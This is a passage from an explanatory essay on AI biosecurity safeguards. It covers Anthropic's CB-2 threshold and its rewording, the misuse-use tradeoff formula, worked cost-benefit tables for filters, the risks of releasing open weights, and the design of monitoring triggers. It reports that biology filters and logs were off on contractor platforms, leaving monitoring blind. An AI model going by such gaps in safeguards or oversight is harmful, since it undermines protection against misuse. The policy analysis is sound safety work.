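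For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on experts, who found that the model had few original ideas, presented guesses as figures and made errors that a non-specialist would miss. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace rare talent. One exercise provides some evidence against that conclusion. Five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease, and the graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. The plant-disease specialists still did slightly better, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

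Anthropic (2026) also treats the later models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower filters of Opus 5, but Opus 5.5 has the expanded filters of the Fable models, which also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic is therefore taking precautions against CB-2 capabilities before it thinks any model has them.

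The CB-2 threshold has changed. It once covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That sounds like it would cross the threshold under the older wording. The expanded filters limited the practical effect, but "not crossed" may mean different things in different years.

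There is also some new evidence about motive. In September 2026 the radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic had found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This makes it harder to assume that nobody would try, though it doesn't establish that these people wanted a weapon or could have made one.

### The case for defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends on the context in which people use a model, so many defences belong outside the model. Anderljung and Hazell give a supporting example. A model that writes a persuasive email usually cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, while the recipient's bank has a better chance of doing so.

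In biology, a supplier that checks its customers can stop an attacker who used any AI model, even one with no filters, or no AI at all. If materials are the missing condition, money spent on keeping them out of reach may do more good than money spent on another filter.

This is a good argument about where to invest, but it doesn't help an AI developer decide what to do this month. The developer can change its own filter within weeks, whereas it has no authority over DNA suppliers and may wait years for a law. It should therefore count only the outside defences that already exist and work.

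Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer defences that act late in the chain of events leading to harm, because the defender can then see what someone has done with the model's output. But they accept restrictions on capabilities when later defences are too weak, the harm is large enough and a targeted restriction is available. For AI that could design toxins, they would route access through the developer's servers, with filters and an approval process for legitimate researchers. Even there, they think controls on the chemicals probably matter more than restrictions on the AI.

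### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every restriction on misuse also hinders legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They assess it by multiplying two ratios:

$$\text{Value Ratio} = \frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

$$\text{Targetedness Ratio} = \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught}} \times \frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}$$

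The product is the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value that it destroys. Above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before we subtract the cost of building it. (In one sentence of their paper they define the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, but only the version in the formula works.)

Suppose a model receives a million legitimate biology requests worth $2 each and ten harmful ones with an expected harm of $100,000 each. The Value Ratio is 0.5, so the model's biology skills do twice as much good as harm. Blocking every biology request catches all of both kinds, which gives a Targetedness Ratio of 1. The product of the two ratios is 0.5, so the block loses twice as much benefit as the harm it prevents. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 15 per cent of the legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 6 and a product of 3. A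 restriction can therefore be worthwhile even when the model does more good than harm without it.

Anthropic started with something close to the first kind of filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Users who asked about their lab results might get answers from a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic chose this because building a better filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, for programmers as well as biologists.

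In August Anthropic replaced the filter, and in its own tests about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to Opus 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Legitimate requests are hard to tell from harmful ones. Scientists developing a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic said that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests but gave no percentage, so outsiders can see that legitimate users gained but cannot calculate the Targetedness Ratio.

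The calculation also requires an average harm per misuse, which depends on whether the missing condition stays missing.

### An invented decision

Suppose AI would add 0.0048 attacks a year, the increase in the earlier example of ten actors, but only if materials became obtainable. The assessor gives that a 10 per cent chance for the coming year, and a successful attack would cost $1 trillion. The expected added loss is

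$$0.10 \times 0.0048 \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$480 \text{ million a year}$$

A safeguard would prevent 80 per cent of this loss. It costs $200 million a year, including the value that legitimate users lose.

| Chance that materials are obtainable | Expected added loss | Loss prevented | Loss prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $48 million | $38 million | −$162 million |
| 5% | $240 million | $192 million | −$8 million |
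| 10% | $480 million | $384 million | +$184 million |
| 50% | $2.4 billion | $1.92 billion | +$1.72 billion |

The safeguard breaks even at a chance of about 5.2 per cent. An assessor who cannot defend 10 per cent may still be able to defend "more than 5", which is enough to decide. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.1 to 50 per cent, the chance could be on either side of break-even, and the next thing to pay for is a study of the materials. A society may also reasonably spend more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure their houses, because a trillion-dollar disaster is worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount.

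The table treats the availability of materials as unknown. Suppose instead that they are definitely blocked today, with a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming obtainable. Once they were obtainable, the safeguard would prevent $3.84 billion of expected loss a year, or $320 million for each month it was running. Keeping it ready and watching suppliers costs $10 million a year.

| Choice | Yearly cost before the change | Gap between change and safeguard | Expected yearly loss from the gap | Total |
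|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | $200 million | None | $0 | $200 million |
| Prepare and watch | $10 million | 1 month | $32 million | $42 million |
| Wait, then build | $0 | 6 months | $192 million | $192 million |
| Prepare, but notice late | $10 million | 12 months | $384 million | $394 million |

Preparing is by far the best choice if somebody notices the change within a month, and the worst if nobody notices for a year. A developer that cannot observe the condition should therefore compare only acting now with waiting. Those two options are almost equal here, and a developer that doubts it would notice the change promptly should act now.

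### Why open weights change the decision

Preparing and waiting both assume that the developer can still restrict the model later. Once the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy and run them. Zhang points out that the developer can no longer update filters, watch for misuse or withdraw access. If materials become obtainable the following year, the prepared filter won't stop people who have already downloaded the model.

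With the invented figures, each month without protection after the condition changes costs $320 million. If people keep using the downloaded model for five years after the change, the gap lasts 60 months and costs $19.2 billion. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to ask whether each condition will stay blocked for as long as the model is useful to an attacker, which is much harder to determine than whether it is blocked on the day of release.

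Releasing a model adds less risk if a rival is about to publish an equally capable one. If the rival publishes six months later, the first release adds risk only if the missing materials become obtainable in that time. A government that could restrict both releases should still consider them together.

Open weights also have real benefits. Researchers can study the model closely, and a hospital can adapt it and run it on its own computers. Because release can't be undone, there is reason to demand stronger evidence beforehand, and the evidence needed depends on the model's ability. Zhang reports that in 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. He adds that government bodies have recognized limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure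 for deciding when to impose them.

A developer that is unsure can host the model first and publish the weights later, after seeing how people use it and whether the missing conditions hold. It cannot recall the weights once they are published. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, which is why ASL-3 includes security measures to protect the weights as well as filters on the model.

### Writing a trigger

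A usable trigger specifies the condition, an observable indicator of it, who checks the indicator and how often, and what action follows. Without these details, a statement such as "We will act if the risk increases" commits nobody to anything.

AI companies' safety policies already have this general form, but their triggers mostly concern the model. The Frontier Model Forum finds that companies have largely converged on the same trigger for biology, which is whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with other resources. It acknowledges that "significantly" leaves a lot to judgement. It also says that information alone may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory and materials, so the threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards. A developer that relies on a missing condition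 needs a second trigger for that condition.

Here is an invented one for materials:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | Customers without a legitimate purpose can buy controlled genetic material |
| Indicator | Suppliers fill at least 2 of 50 authorized test orders for harmless material that their own rules say they should question |
| Who checks | An independent biosecurity group, which reports to the developer and a regulator at the same time |
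| How often | Every three months, and within two weeks of any change in the screening rules |
| What follows | The developer turns on the prepared filter within 30 days and keeps it on until two successive checks find no failures |

The indicator needs a threshold chosen in advance, and whoever sets it should know what the check could miss. Even if suppliers question all 50 test orders, the true failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent, and an attacker can try many suppliers. The developer might therefore want more test orders, or a filter that turns on after a single failure. If a check does not take place, the safest rule is to treat the condition as met until the check is done.

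Indicators can also lose their value. Anthropic plans to retire its DNA-screening test because it doubts that a high score means the design would work in a laboratory. That is a sensible reason to change a test, but a company could also change one to quietly move a threshold that a model is about to cross. To prevent this, the trigger can require the company to publish the result under both the old and new versions of the test for at least one release.

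The person who checks a finding should have no stake in the result. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 findings, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it criticizes Anthropic for relying on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry, and for not disclosing any outside check of the chemical and biological results. A reviewer with access to the unpublished data could at least check whether it supports the conclusion.

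Someone also has to check that the response works. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters were off on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested its models. The same setting also disabled the logs, so normal monitoring could not reveal the gap. Anthropic later reviewed the 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. A regular test could have exposed the problem much earlier. In such a test, someone goes through every channel by which people reach the model, including those meant only for staff and contractors, and sends requests that the filter should block.
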